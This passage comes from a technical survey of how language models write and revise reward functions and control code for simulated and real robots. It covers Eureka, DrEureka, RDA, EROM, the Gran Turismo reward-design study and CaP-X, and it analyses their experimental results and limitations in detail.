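The same ambiguity appears in the reflections that Ma and colleagues published. One humanoid reward included a posture component, the exponential of the torso's height. It stayed at about 3.3 throughout training, and GPT-4 concluded that it had little effect. But *e*¹·² is about 3.3, so the average height was close to 1.2 metres, and the humanoid may already have been upright enough. The table did show a real imbalance, because the speed component had grown to 204. GPT-4 scaled both components down and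 added an energy penalty, and fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate, so some of that gain could be due to chance.

In another example, two robot hands pass an object from one palm to the other. GPT-4 started from a human-written reward equivalent to exp(−10*d* − 0.2*r*), where *d* is the object's distance from its target and *r* is its rotation error. The rotation statistic barely changed during training. GPT-4's stated plan was to make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part unchanged, but its code was equivalent to exp(−12.5*d* − 0.1*r*), which halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%, probably because the fitness function for this task checks only distance, so reducing the emphasis on rotation helped.

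A third reflection led GPT-4 to add a flawed penalty to the reward for turning an object in one hand to a target orientation. The penalty was meant to discourage spinning the object too fast. Above a threshold of 5 radians per second, it was exp(−10(ω − 5)), where ω is the speed of rotation. This is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.00005 at 6 radians per second, so the hand can avoid the penalty by spinning the object faster. In the next table, a penalty near zero could mean that the object rarely spins fast or that it spins very fast. Fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

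Eureka can make progress despite such errors because only one of the 16 candidates needs to score higher, and the fitness function selects it whether or not GPT-4's explanation was right. An engineer who uses those explanations to diagnose the robot should therefore check them against the code.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robot bodies, including a quadcopter, four-legged robots, humanoids and pairs of five-fingered hands. They used gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They compared Eureka's reward functions with ones written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

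Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, a figure that includes ties. Eureka did as well or better on 24 of 29 tasks, including all nine from one benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks from another. The average improvement was 52% on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness function and 1 is the result of the expert reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 so that a few extreme results, such as a cabinet-opening reward that had scored 11.98, would not dominate the average.

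The comparison favours Eureka in one respect, because its final rewards were chosen from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that later graded them. Retraining with each final reward five times reduces the effect of luck in that choice. The experts also had an advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to their rewards.

A policy can also get a high fitness score without doing the intended task, because the fitness function may measure only part of it. One of the two-handed tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the success test checks only whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so a policy could pass without pouring anything. Starting from the human reward, Eureka raised the success rate on this task from 11% to 91%.

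Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, show how much the feedback contributed. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 32 rewards in a single round, and the best of them did worse on average than the best after two rounds of 16, so the loop's gains do not come only from sampling many rewards and keeping the best. In the second, Ma and colleagues removed the reward reflection and showed GPT-4 only the history of the fitness score. The average normalised score on the nine single-benchmark tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on robots that have many joints and measurements to coordinate.

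Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to the fitness score's lack of *credit assignment*, meaning that the score does not show which part of a reward is responsible for the result. They also cite Booth and colleagues, who found that a reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. A table of components shows how the algorithm being used responded to each part. The ablation did not compare numbers with text or video, because both versions used only numbers. The 28.6% therefore measures the value of dividing the score into parts.

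### The humanoid that ran fast and badly

For the running humanoid, the fitness function measures only speed. Eureka's reflection adds statistics for the components GPT-4 included in the reward, such as torso height or energy use. A humanoid that hops on one foot or flails its arms can still have a good speed, a normal torso height and modest energy use. The statistics would not reveal the gait unless GPT-4 had written a component for that particular fault before training.

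Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka-HF (for human feedback), in which a person watched the learned behaviour and typed a comment in everyday language, which replaced the table of training statistics. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and there were five rounds.

| What the person commented on | What GPT-4 changed |
|---|---|
| The humanoid moved in forward squat jumps | It added points for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for leaving the ground |
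| It walked like a duck, with a very low torso | It added points for height and a penalty for a low torso |
| It hopped on one foot | It added penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation, but dropped the low-torso penalty |
| The low-torso penalty was missing | It restored the penalty |

In the comments, the person described faults that nobody had listed in advance, as well as the effects of code that did not match its label. GPT-4's reward for "alternating leg movements" was given for any difference between two joint readings, so a robot could get it by holding a lopsided pose. That may have contributed to the hopping. The last comment was about the code itself, so the person was not relying on the behaviour alone.

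Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had no part in the research one video of each humanoid, in random order, and asked which they preferred. The first version of the paper gives the figures, as Ma and colleagues reported them in October 2023:

| Method | Forward speed | Viewers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
| Eureka-HF with human comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

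The humanoid trained with human comments was 26% slower than the one trained without them, but three times as many students preferred it. Selecting policies by fitness would have rejected it. If the students had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence is still thin, since the students compared only one pair of videos and one person's comments shaped the reward. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of numbers, because the comments contained information from watching the robot that the automatic table lacked. It does show that a person could use that information to steer GPT-4 in very few attempts.

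In the automatic version, a human still has to choose the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge much the same problem and give "running in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to write as a formula.

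### Safety instructions for real robots

An unnatural gait matters more when the policy has to run on a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) observe in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. In those cases, Eureka's selection step favours rewards that lack safety terms, such as a penalty for high motor torque. An engineer could add these terms afterwards, but too large a penalty can make the robot so cautious that it hardly moves.

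DrEureka instead adds a safety instruction to the task description. It asks the language model to consider stability, smoothness and other desirable qualities while writing the reward, so that the model can balance these terms against the rest. This changes which candidate rewards the model writes, but the fitness function still selects among them without checking how safely the resulting policies move.

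The system then prepares the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world. It varies one physical property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the policy still succeeds. The language model receives these ranges and selects which properties to vary during further training, and by how much. Varying properties during training, known as *domain randomisation*, helps a policy handle conditions that the designers cannot predict exactly. Ma and colleagues tested all the final policies on the real robot, because each had trained under different conditions and simulation scores could not rank them fairly.

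On a small four-legged robot, DrEureka's policies ran 34% faster and travelled 20% farther over various terrains than those trained with a human-designed set-up. When turning a cube in a robot hand, its best policy made nearly 300% more rotations than the human-developed one. DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball for minutes at a time. These trials test whether the motion works on real motors, which the simulation score could not, but speed and distance still leave out much about how the robot moves.

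### Giving the model a longer memory

Eureka's prompt contains only the last winning reward and its reflection, so GPT-4 cannot learn from the other 15 candidates or from earlier rounds. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a compact record of the whole search. The *reward observation space* in the title consists of the measurements a reward uses, such as fingertip positions, and the operations it performs on them.

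Their table lists every available measurement, how many rewards have used it, and how much success it has contributed. They divide each reward's success rate equally among its measurements, so if a reward with four measurements achieves 80% success, each receives 0.2. They then encourage the language model to try measurements with high contributions and few uses. Equal division is crude because a useless measurement gets the same credit as the one that made the reward work, but over many rewards the useful measurements should end up with higher contributions.

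The method also separates choosing measurements from deciding how to combine them, and checks that the task description matches the success test. The two sometimes conflict in Eureka's benchmarks. For example, the official description of the DoorOpenInward task is to close an open door, but the task's name and success test are for opening a closed one.

Heng and colleagues' method improved modestly on Eureka when both used the same GPT-4 version and the same number of rounds and candidates. It did better on 9 of the 20 two-handed tasks, equally well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. The researchers attribute the losses to success thresholds that kept the model searching for new measurements when it should have been refining the formula. On two of the six tasks, a lower threshold put their method ahead of Eureka.

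### Eureka among its successors

Later researchers have replaced the language model and changed the search. The Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra and trains only four policies, in two rounds of two. The model compares the candidates, whereas Eureka used a fixed rule. *MLREF* (2026) uses Eureka as a main baseline, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the rewards.

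The original papers make it hard to tell which changes matter, because the methods differ in models, simulators and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six of the methods under matched training budgets. REvolve, which maintains several populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other five methods performed surprisingly similarly. Improvements shrank after the early rounds, probably because most rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

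The benchmark also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
- summarising the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four rounds.

Summaries helped, which supports condensing the training record as Eureka does. A longer history also helped, which supports Heng and colleagues' criticism of Eureka's short memory.

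None of this fixed the gait. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 trained policies on humanoid tasks. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar scores, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not just the search. In their 2023 paper, Ma and colleagues had suggested that a vision-language model could use videos of the policy to write the comments that a person had supplied for the running humanoid. The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues present in *RDA*, replaces Eureka's numerical reflection with this kind of visual analysis.

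## Adding video of the robot to the reward-writing loop

In Eureka's human-feedback experiment, a person had to watch the humanoid and describe its gait to GPT-4. Once language models could read images, researchers could try showing them the robot directly. *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) describes an early and very small test of this idea, using a method called EROM.

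EROM keeps Eureka's loop and most of its prompts but adds images. Before writing the first rewards, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images) receives a still image of the robot at rest. After each round, it receives the usual table of numbers and a one-minute video of the best policy's training, cut into 200 frames. Narin, who lists a high school as his affiliation, ran everything on one consumer graphics card and spent about $40 on GPT-4V. The card's memory limited him to two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and both had to run forward as fast as possible.

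In the most informative of Narin's three tests, GPT-4V started from the same reward code and statistics each time, and wrote 32 revised rewards from the statistics alone and another 32 from the statistics plus the video. The second test compared 32 first-round rewards written with and without the still image. The third ran the whole loop for five rounds of eight rewards. In each case Narin retrained the best reward five times, and the table gives the average and spread of those runs.

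| Test | Ant, no images | Ant, images | Humanoid, no images | Humanoid, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with the feedback | 3.38 ± 0.39 | 6.13 ± 0.95 | 4.81 ± 0.70 | 5.42 ± 0.27 |
| Still image at the start | 1.76 ± 0.87 | 6.38 ± 1.89 | 5.33 ± 0.39 | 3.17 ± 0.30 |
| Both, over five rounds | 3.68 ± 0.71 | 7.27 ± 0.36 | 4.21 ± 0.53 | 5.26 ± 0.29 |

These figures measure distance gained, so a higher number means a faster robot, though Narin labels them "success rates". The video improved the ant's score by 81% and the humanoid's by 13%. The still image raised the ant's score but cut the humanoid's by 41%.

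The spreads in the table understate the uncertainty because they include random variation from retraining one reward, but not from which rewards GPT-4V wrote. The humanoid results without images suggest that this second source of variation is large. The best score among them, 5.33, came from a single round with no feedback, while five rounds with feedback reached only 4.21. If two searches can differ that much, the humanoid's gain of 0.61 from video could easily be chance. The ant's gain is larger, but it also comes from one pair of searches. Narin calls the work a proof of concept and asks readers to treat the benefit of images as tentative until someone runs more experiments.

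The test also couldn't detect the improvement one would most expect from video. It used distance both to choose the winning rewards and to grade them, so a humanoid that learned to run properly at the same speed would have scored no higher.

### How the Reward Design Agent turns video into code

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) changes the rule for choosing a winner as well as the feedback. Instead of the reward with the highest fitness, RDA keeps the one whose policy best follows the instruction in the eyes of GPT-5, the vision-language model that also writes the rewards. Lee and colleagues run five rounds of the following steps, the first of which happens only once:

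1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the simulator code, looks at a picture of the scene, and divides the task into roughly five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes four or eight reward functions, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward, and RDA records three attempts by each policy.
4. For every attempt, GPT-5 receives 20 images and the value of each reward component at each recorded step. It describes the robot's behaviour in each subtask, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
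5. RDA averages the scores over subtasks and attempts, and keeps the reward with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 rewrites the subtask that contributed most to unintended behaviour, if there is one, and then revises the reward code to address the main failure.

In PlugCharger, one of the published examples, an arm has to pick up a charger and push it into a socket. The benchmark counts a success when the charger is within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its final position. The arm grasped the charger, lifted it, carried it to the socket, then stopped in front of the opening. GPT-5 gave full marks for the first three subtasks, half for alignment and nothing for insertion, which averages 0.7. It noted that the reward for approaching the socket had levelled off, so the last push would have added little reward.

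The repair added a term of the form exp(−*d*/0.01), where *d* is the distance to the goal in metres. A typical first-round reward for this task used exp(−*d*/0.05). Moving the charger from 10 millimetres away to 5 adds only 0.09 to the older term but 0.24 to the new one, so the new term rewards closing the last few millimetres much more strongly.

### From leaning on a box to pushing it with both hands

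In the humanoid package task, the robot has to walk up to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target. The box measures 80 centimetres on each side but weighs only about 2.6 kilograms, going by the density in the simulator code. An attempt succeeds and ends as soon as the box's centre is within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally, at any height. As the code is written, a box flying over the target would therefore count as delivered. Eureka's humanoid learned to throw the box and succeeded in 95% of attempts.

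In RDA's published example, the humanoid crouched behind the box, leaned its torso against it and pushed it most of the way. GPT-5 gave full marks for two subtasks, walking behind the box and lining up with the target, and half marks for the other five, for an average of 0.64. One of those five was the final placement, although the attempt never registered a success.

The comment on hand contact was more useful than the score. GPT-5 reported that the robot was leaning its upper body on the box and touching it only weakly with its hands. It attributed this to the reward, in which the terms for moving the box forward outweighed the term for using the hands. It then rewrote the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push.

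The new code gives each hand a contact score between 0 and 1. The earlier reward averaged the two scores, while the revised one multiplies the rewards for forward motion and progress by the smaller score. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0.1, the average is 0.45 but the multiplier is only 0.1. The robot therefore earns almost nothing for pushing with its torso unless both hands are in place.

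The contact score is also flawed, because it measures position rather than touch. It is roughly exp(−5*d*), where *d* is the distance from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face. Two palms pressed flat against the box, each 20 centimetres to one side of the centre, score about 0.36, which is less than two hands would score if held close to the centre without touching the box. As with Eureka's "alternating leg movements", the formula doesn't fully measure what its label describes, but RDA will film the next policy, which gives GPT-5 another chance to detect the problem.

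The humanoid reached a 100% success rate within the first two rounds, when its alignment score was still 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68 by the fourth or fifth round (Lee and colleagues give both numbers). The success rate alone would have given no reason to change anything after the second round. Eureka's policy had an alignment score of 0.28. The project page, *RDA*, describes the method as the only one to solve package delivery, which is true only if "solve" includes how the package is delivered.

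The seriousness of the leaning depends on how the instruction is worded. In a short version, the humanoid must stand behind the package, maintain contact and push, and a robot that leans with its torso arguably does all three. A longer version, used in the published example, requires it to use both hands. Even when a model can see what the robot did on video, someone still has to specify which ways of doing the task are acceptable.

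### Alignment and success on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They ran Eureka with the same GPT-5 model, instructions and amount of training. For comparison, they also trained policies on the benchmarks' own detailed rewards and on a bare reward of 1 for success.

Lee and colleagues measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 look at 50 images from each of five videos per policy and rate how well the robot followed the instruction, from 1 to 5. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Success is the benchmark's own pass-or-fail test.

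| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-designed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the human-designed rewards on HumanoidBench. The table instead uses the values from the paper's main chart, which match the averages of the task-by-task results.

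On the short tabletop tasks, Eureka succeeded nearly as often as RDA despite having only numerical feedback. RDA's small lead comes entirely from PlugCharger, where it succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. On the other 11 tasks, Eureka's success rate averages 95% and RDA's 92%. Similar success rates could still hide a difference in behaviour. Both methods lifted a peg upright in every attempt, but GPT-4.1 gave RDA an alignment score of 1.00 and Eureka 0.46.

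The humanoid tasks show a larger gap in alignment, and the individual results are uneven:

| Task | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment | RDA success | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The basketball scores are hard to believe. RDA's humanoid never put the ball in the basket, yet it received a perfect alignment score, which should mean that it achieved every goal as intended. Lee and colleagues noticed that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. GPT-4.1 apparently gave full marks to an incomplete performance. This task accounts for more than half of RDA's total lead in alignment on HumanoidBench. Without it, RDA averages 0.60 and Eureka averages 0.46.

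Lee and colleagues say they calculated alignment scores by dividing the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but they report several lower ones. They probably mapped a rating of 1 to 0 and a rating of 5 to 1. If so, 0.70 corresponds to an average rating of 3.8, just short of "mostly correct", and 0.47 corresponds to 2.9, about "partially correct".

RDA's lower success rate on the humanoid tasks may result from its stricter requirements, since a robot that must push a box with both hands has fewer ways to succeed than one allowed to throw it. The difference may also be noise, because each task has only three training runs per method, and a single failed run would account for RDA's success rate of 0.67 on the pushing task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA sometimes succeeds less often than Eureka and present alignment as their main contribution.

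### Better diagnosis or better selection

Lee and colleagues tested which part of RDA mattered by adding its parts to Eureka one at a time, on PlugCharger and the package task.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus continuing from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus visual analysis of attempts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

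Visual analysis brought by far the largest gain in alignment. Lee and colleagues attribute the final gain in success to the subtasks, but that gain is doubtful because RDA averages 0.83 in the full results (0.67 on PlugCharger and 1.00 on the package task), the same as the version without subtasks.

Lee and colleagues conclude that visual feedback is the critical mechanism. The ablation supports this only for the analysis step as a whole, which does several things at once.

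The video affects both diagnosis and selection. GPT-5 uses its comments on the video to decide what to change, and its scores determine which reward is kept. Better alignment could come from either. Lee and colleagues did not test the two separately, which they could have done by selecting with the visual scores while showing GPT-5 only statistics, and then doing the reverse.

Their test of the number of candidates partly answers the question. With one reward per round, RDA had no candidates to choose between within a round, but it still reached an alignment of 0.46 on the same two tasks, compared with 0.31 for Eureka with its usual number of candidates. That suggests the comments help. With eight rewards per round, RDA's alignment rose to 0.84 and its success from 0.20 to 1.00. Selection therefore also seems to matter a great deal, although more candidates would probably help under any sensible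 rule for choosing among them.

The analysis step also gives GPT-5 more than images. It receives the reward components step by step for individual attempts, whereas Eureka receives statistics from the training process. Many of GPT-5's explanations cite these step-by-step values. On the package task, it cited contact values of 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40 as evidence of a problem with the hands. On PlugCharger, the numbers alone are enough to see that the reward levels off. Testing a version with the same values but no images would show how much the images contributed.

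RDA and the Eureka baseline also use different prompts. RDA prompts GPT-5 to look for unnatural or unintended behaviour, such as crawling instead of walking, and to revise subtasks to prevent it. The Eureka baseline uses prompts for a reward that maximises task success. DrEureka had already shown that a sentence about safe behaviour can change the rewards a model writes, so adding similar instructions to Eureka's prompts might give it some of RDA's advantage.

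Finally, the measure of alignment resembles the one that guided the search. GPT-5 chose policies by judging how they looked, and GPT-4.1, another vision-language model from OpenAI, graded them. Lee and colleagues used a different model for grading to reduce bias, but two models can still make the same mistakes. A comparison by human viewers, like the one for Eureka's humanoids, would have been more convincing.

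The method also takes a lot of computing time for long tasks. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a complete search takes 20 to 40 hours of computing for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task. Both searches have five rounds, so most of the difference comes from the humanoid task's slower simulator.

### Racing without a fitness function

Video can also replace the fitness function when nobody knows how to write one. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a car in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". (Yecheng Jason Ma, who led the work on Eureka, is a different person.) The team's benchmark was GT Sophy, a racing agent that plays better than human champions. Experts took a long time to design its reward.

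In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards. A filter based on a version of the trajectory alignment coefficient keeps the five that agree best with earlier preferences. After one car is trained on each of these rewards, GPT-4.1 compares every pair of cars using video and recorded driving data, and a statistical model turns the ten comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers then watches the winner and writes a comment for the next round.

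The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing, and each search collected at most 40. The tests of the other parts are more informative, because the researchers removed the choice among candidates in one variant and the human comments in another. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Choice of the best car | Comments | Valid cars | Better than GT Sophy |
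|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | GPT-4.1 chooses from five | Human | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | No choice | Human | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | GPT-4.1 chooses from five | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A car is valid if it spends no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Replacing the human comments with a language model's reduced the number of valid cars from ten to three, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Removing the choice among five cars had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance given only ten runs. In this experiment, a model could take over the selection of cars, but its comments were much less useful than a person's. RDA's results suggest that GPT-5 writes more useful comments on robots, though the difference could come from the newer model, the division into subtasks or the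 tasks themselves.

Ma and colleagues also tested what GPT-4.1 needed for its comparisons. Ten people who knew the game labelled pairs of cars from 100 possible pairs, and the researchers measured how often GPT-4.1 agreed with them:

| Source of the preference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Other people | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and driving data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with driving data only | 71.5% |
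| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Adding video to the driving data improved agreement by less than three points, which may be chance with so few pairs. The people had judged from video alone, which contained enough information for them to agree with one another most of the time. GPT-4.1 could not extract much of that information, so little of it was usable by the model in Xu and colleagues' sense.

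This makes the missing version of RDA, with step-by-step numbers and no images, more interesting. Numbers may be more useful for racing than for walking, because racing data directly record contact with other cars and time off the track, while the signs of a humanoid's awkward gait are spread across dozens of joint angles. The benefit of video depends on what the sensors already record and on how well the model reads images, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model.

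The same system used one-sentence descriptions to train cars to race in reverse and to drift through corners. Ma and colleagues ran one search for each task and judged the results by watching them, so they don't claim that the driving is the best possible. Both are still good examples of tasks where people can easily recognise success but would find it awkward to write a reward directly.

Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026), an open-source program, combines the two kinds of evaluation. A user types a request such as "do a backflip", and a language model writes a reward function and separate evaluation code. After training, this code and a vision-language model evaluate the policy in parallel, and another component combines their results. If the policy fails, a language model diagnoses the fault, rewrites the reward and can also change the learning algorithm's settings.

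For a backflip, the code could check exactly how far the body rotated, while the video judge could flag a landing on the head. Letting the model adjust the learning settings could also help with the mismatches between reward and learner that Booth and colleagues found. Krafton AI supplies ten simulated environments and supports 90 more, but the program's introductory documentation includes no test results.

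## Program output, camera images and text descriptions as feedback for robot-controlling code

Eureka and RDA have to train a policy, often for hours, before they can evaluate its reward function. In code-as-policy, the robot can run the language model's program immediately, and the model can revise it as soon as the run ends.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this quick cycle to test what a model should see between one program and the next. Its benchmark has seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking cubes that already form a tower, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. Twelve language models attempted the tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. They included several open models as well as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best models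 at the end of 2025.

A program for stacking a red cube on a green one can be about a dozen lines long. It looks up where both cubes are and how tall they are, calculates where the red cube has to go, gets a grasp, closes the gripper, moves the arm and lets go. Ready-made functions do the difficult parts. One finds a named object in the camera image, another generates a grasp, and a solver works out the joint angles. Any of these can fail, which makes the program fail even if its own code is correct.

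### Four amounts of feedback

The benchmark's conditions, or tiers, vary both the functions and the feedback. The four tiers in the table use the same functions and the same imperfect, camera-based estimates of where things are, but differ in what the model receives after its program runs.

| Tier | Feedback after each program |
|---|---|
| S2 | None, because the model writes only one program |
| M1 | Everything the program printed, and any error messages |
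| M2 | The same as M1, plus the current camera image |
| M3 | The same as M1, plus a vision-language model's text about what changed |

In M1, M2 and M3, the simulator does not reset between programs. If the first program knocks the cube over, the second has to pick it up from where it fell. The model decides when to stop.

Most models did better in M1 than in S2. Adding the camera image in M2 lowered the success rate below its level in M1. The text in M3 raised it above both M1 and M2, and Fu and colleagues report that this held across all the tasks.

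The improvement from S2 to M1 comes partly from having more chances, since a model in M1 can try again after a bad grasp. No tier allowed a second program without showing any output from the first, so the benefit of retrying can't be separated from the benefit of seeing the output. Comparisons among M1, M2 and M3 isolate the effect of feedback better, because all three allow repeated attempts. Trials with feedback also took longer. When Gemini 3 Pro stacked cubes, an average trial lasted 20 seconds in S2, 61 in M1 and 114 in M3.

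### Why a picture could make the code worse

The result for M2 is surprising because M2 includes everything in M1, so adding the image can't have removed any information. The theory of usable information assumes that a reader can ignore an unhelpful input, but these models evidently did not ignore the image.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a "cross-modal alignment gap". Developers rarely train models to reason about program code together with images of what the code made a robot do, so the models have trouble using such images when writing code. None of the experiments tests this hypothesis directly. Fu and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which text feedback beat raw images, but mostly in structured environments that, unlike a robot's surroundings, come with an exact text description of their state.

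More ordinary explanations would fit the result equally well. A control program needs positions in metres, which are easier to get from printed output than from a picture. The gripper may hide the object from the camera. A model might also see a cube in roughly the right place and stop too early.

Stopping at the wrong time was a problem in CaP-Agent0, the more elaborate system that Fu and colleagues built on these findings. They tried to fix it with a stricter prompt that told the model to distrust printed messages and look for explicit evidence that each step had worked. Successes fell from 478 to 458 out of 700, a difference small enough to be chance. Peg insertion failed all 100 times with either prompt. Feedback that arrives after the program has finished can't correct a movement in progress, and Fu and colleagues note that code-based control remains brittle in tasks such as insertion,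 which need continuous visual correction.

RDA's gains from visual analysis are consistent with the M2 result, because GPT-5 described what it saw in words before revising the code, which is closer to M3 than to M2.

### What the describer adds besides words

It would be easy to conclude from M3 that text is a better medium than images. But the describer in M3 does several things that the camera in M2 does not:

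- It compares the previous image with the current one, while a model in M2 has to think of making that comparison.
- It knows the task, and it gives an opinion on whether the robot has completed it.
- It describes the scene before the first program, including the details that matter for the task.
- It is always Gemini 3 Pro, whichever model writes the code.

The describer can also do some of the planning. In one test on a real robot arm, the instruction was to place a blue cube on a yellow one. The cubes were stacked with the blue one at the bottom, the yellow one in the middle and a green one on top. The description included this arrangement and listed the steps: remove the green cube, move the yellow one, then put the blue one on it. The program followed that order. A model that received only a photograph would have had to work out the order itself.

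A text description of the starting position may be especially useful when the instruction doesn't mention an obstacle. In the simulated re-stacking task, models given a simple instruction and no visual input did not write code to check the cubes' starting arrangement, and failed. Fu and colleagues therefore ran that task only in the tiers with several turns.

Fu and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest describer available, so that weak descriptions would not hide the value of the method. This makes sense for estimating how much descriptions can help, but it also gives every weaker model in the comparison the benefit of Gemini 3 Pro's ability to interpret images. For a model that accepts only text, M3 is the first tier that provides any information about the scene beyond what its own program measures.

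Gemini 3 Pro is the most informative case because the same model reads the images and writes the code. Fu and colleagues describe M3's advantage over direct images as consistent across models. If it holds for Gemini 3 Pro, a better ability to read images can't be the reason. The advantage would have to come from reading the image in a separate step, comparing two images, or judging whether the task is complete. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the coding model both images and asking it to describe the difference before it writes any code.

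Text descriptions can partly make up for less convenient tools. In tier M4, Gemini 3 Pro had only basic functions, such as finding an object's outline or solving for joint angles, but received text descriptions after each program. It did better than in S2, where it had the convenient functions but only one try, and about as well as in M3.

### Programs that print their own evidence

A model in M1 receives no picture, but it controls what its program prints. The more successful models added print statements for internal values, such as an object's estimated position, and used the output to plan the next attempt. For example, a program could compare the heights of two cubes to check whether one was on top of the other.

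One published program shows how such a check works. The task was to lift a red cube, and the first grasp had failed. The new program:

1. finds the red cube in the camera image;
2. takes every tenth row of pixels, or a similar sample, from the cube's outline and uses the depth camera to convert them into points in space;
3. averages the height of those points and prints it;
4. treats the cube as lifted if the average is above 15 centimetres;
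5. otherwise opens the gripper, moves the arm out of the camera's way, looks again and retries the grasp.

The cube is about 5 centimetres tall, so the threshold clearly separates a cube on the table from one in the air. The program therefore computes its own scalar metric. The model can add such a measurement after a failure, but choosing one that would reveal the fault is still guesswork.

Printed numbers can reveal errors that would be hard to see in a photograph. In a re-stacking run, the log gave the position of the red cube as (0.69, 0.12, −0.09), in metres from the robot's base. The function that proposes grasps had returned (0.04, 0.09, −0.04), about 65 centimetres from the cube and almost inside the base. The model noticed the mismatch and changed the program to ignore any proposed grasp within 20 centimetres of the base and instead reach for the cube's position from above.

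Fu and colleagues point out that the repair is narrow. A grasp 30 centimetres from the base would pass the check but still miss the cube by at least 40 centimetres. Comparing the grasp with the cube's position would have caught both errors. When several models proposed programs and another call combined them, the combined program more often included a fallback before anything had failed.

A program's own checks can also miss mistakes, because they use the same functions that may have caused them. In a harder set of tasks, the function that finds objects often picked out a can of tomato sauce when the program asked for the alphabet soup. A program that lifts the wrong can and then measures the height of "the alphabet soup" could print a height that suggests success. A separate look at the scene could catch this kind of error. CaP-Agent0 put the soup in the basket in only 1 of 50 trials when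 the objects had changed places, though bad grasps and collisions also caused failures in these tasks.

On one of the real robots, a program can request that second look itself. It can outline several candidate objects on the camera image, send the image to Gemini 3 Pro with a question such as which outline to pick, and continue according to the model's text answer.

### Separating finding from grasping

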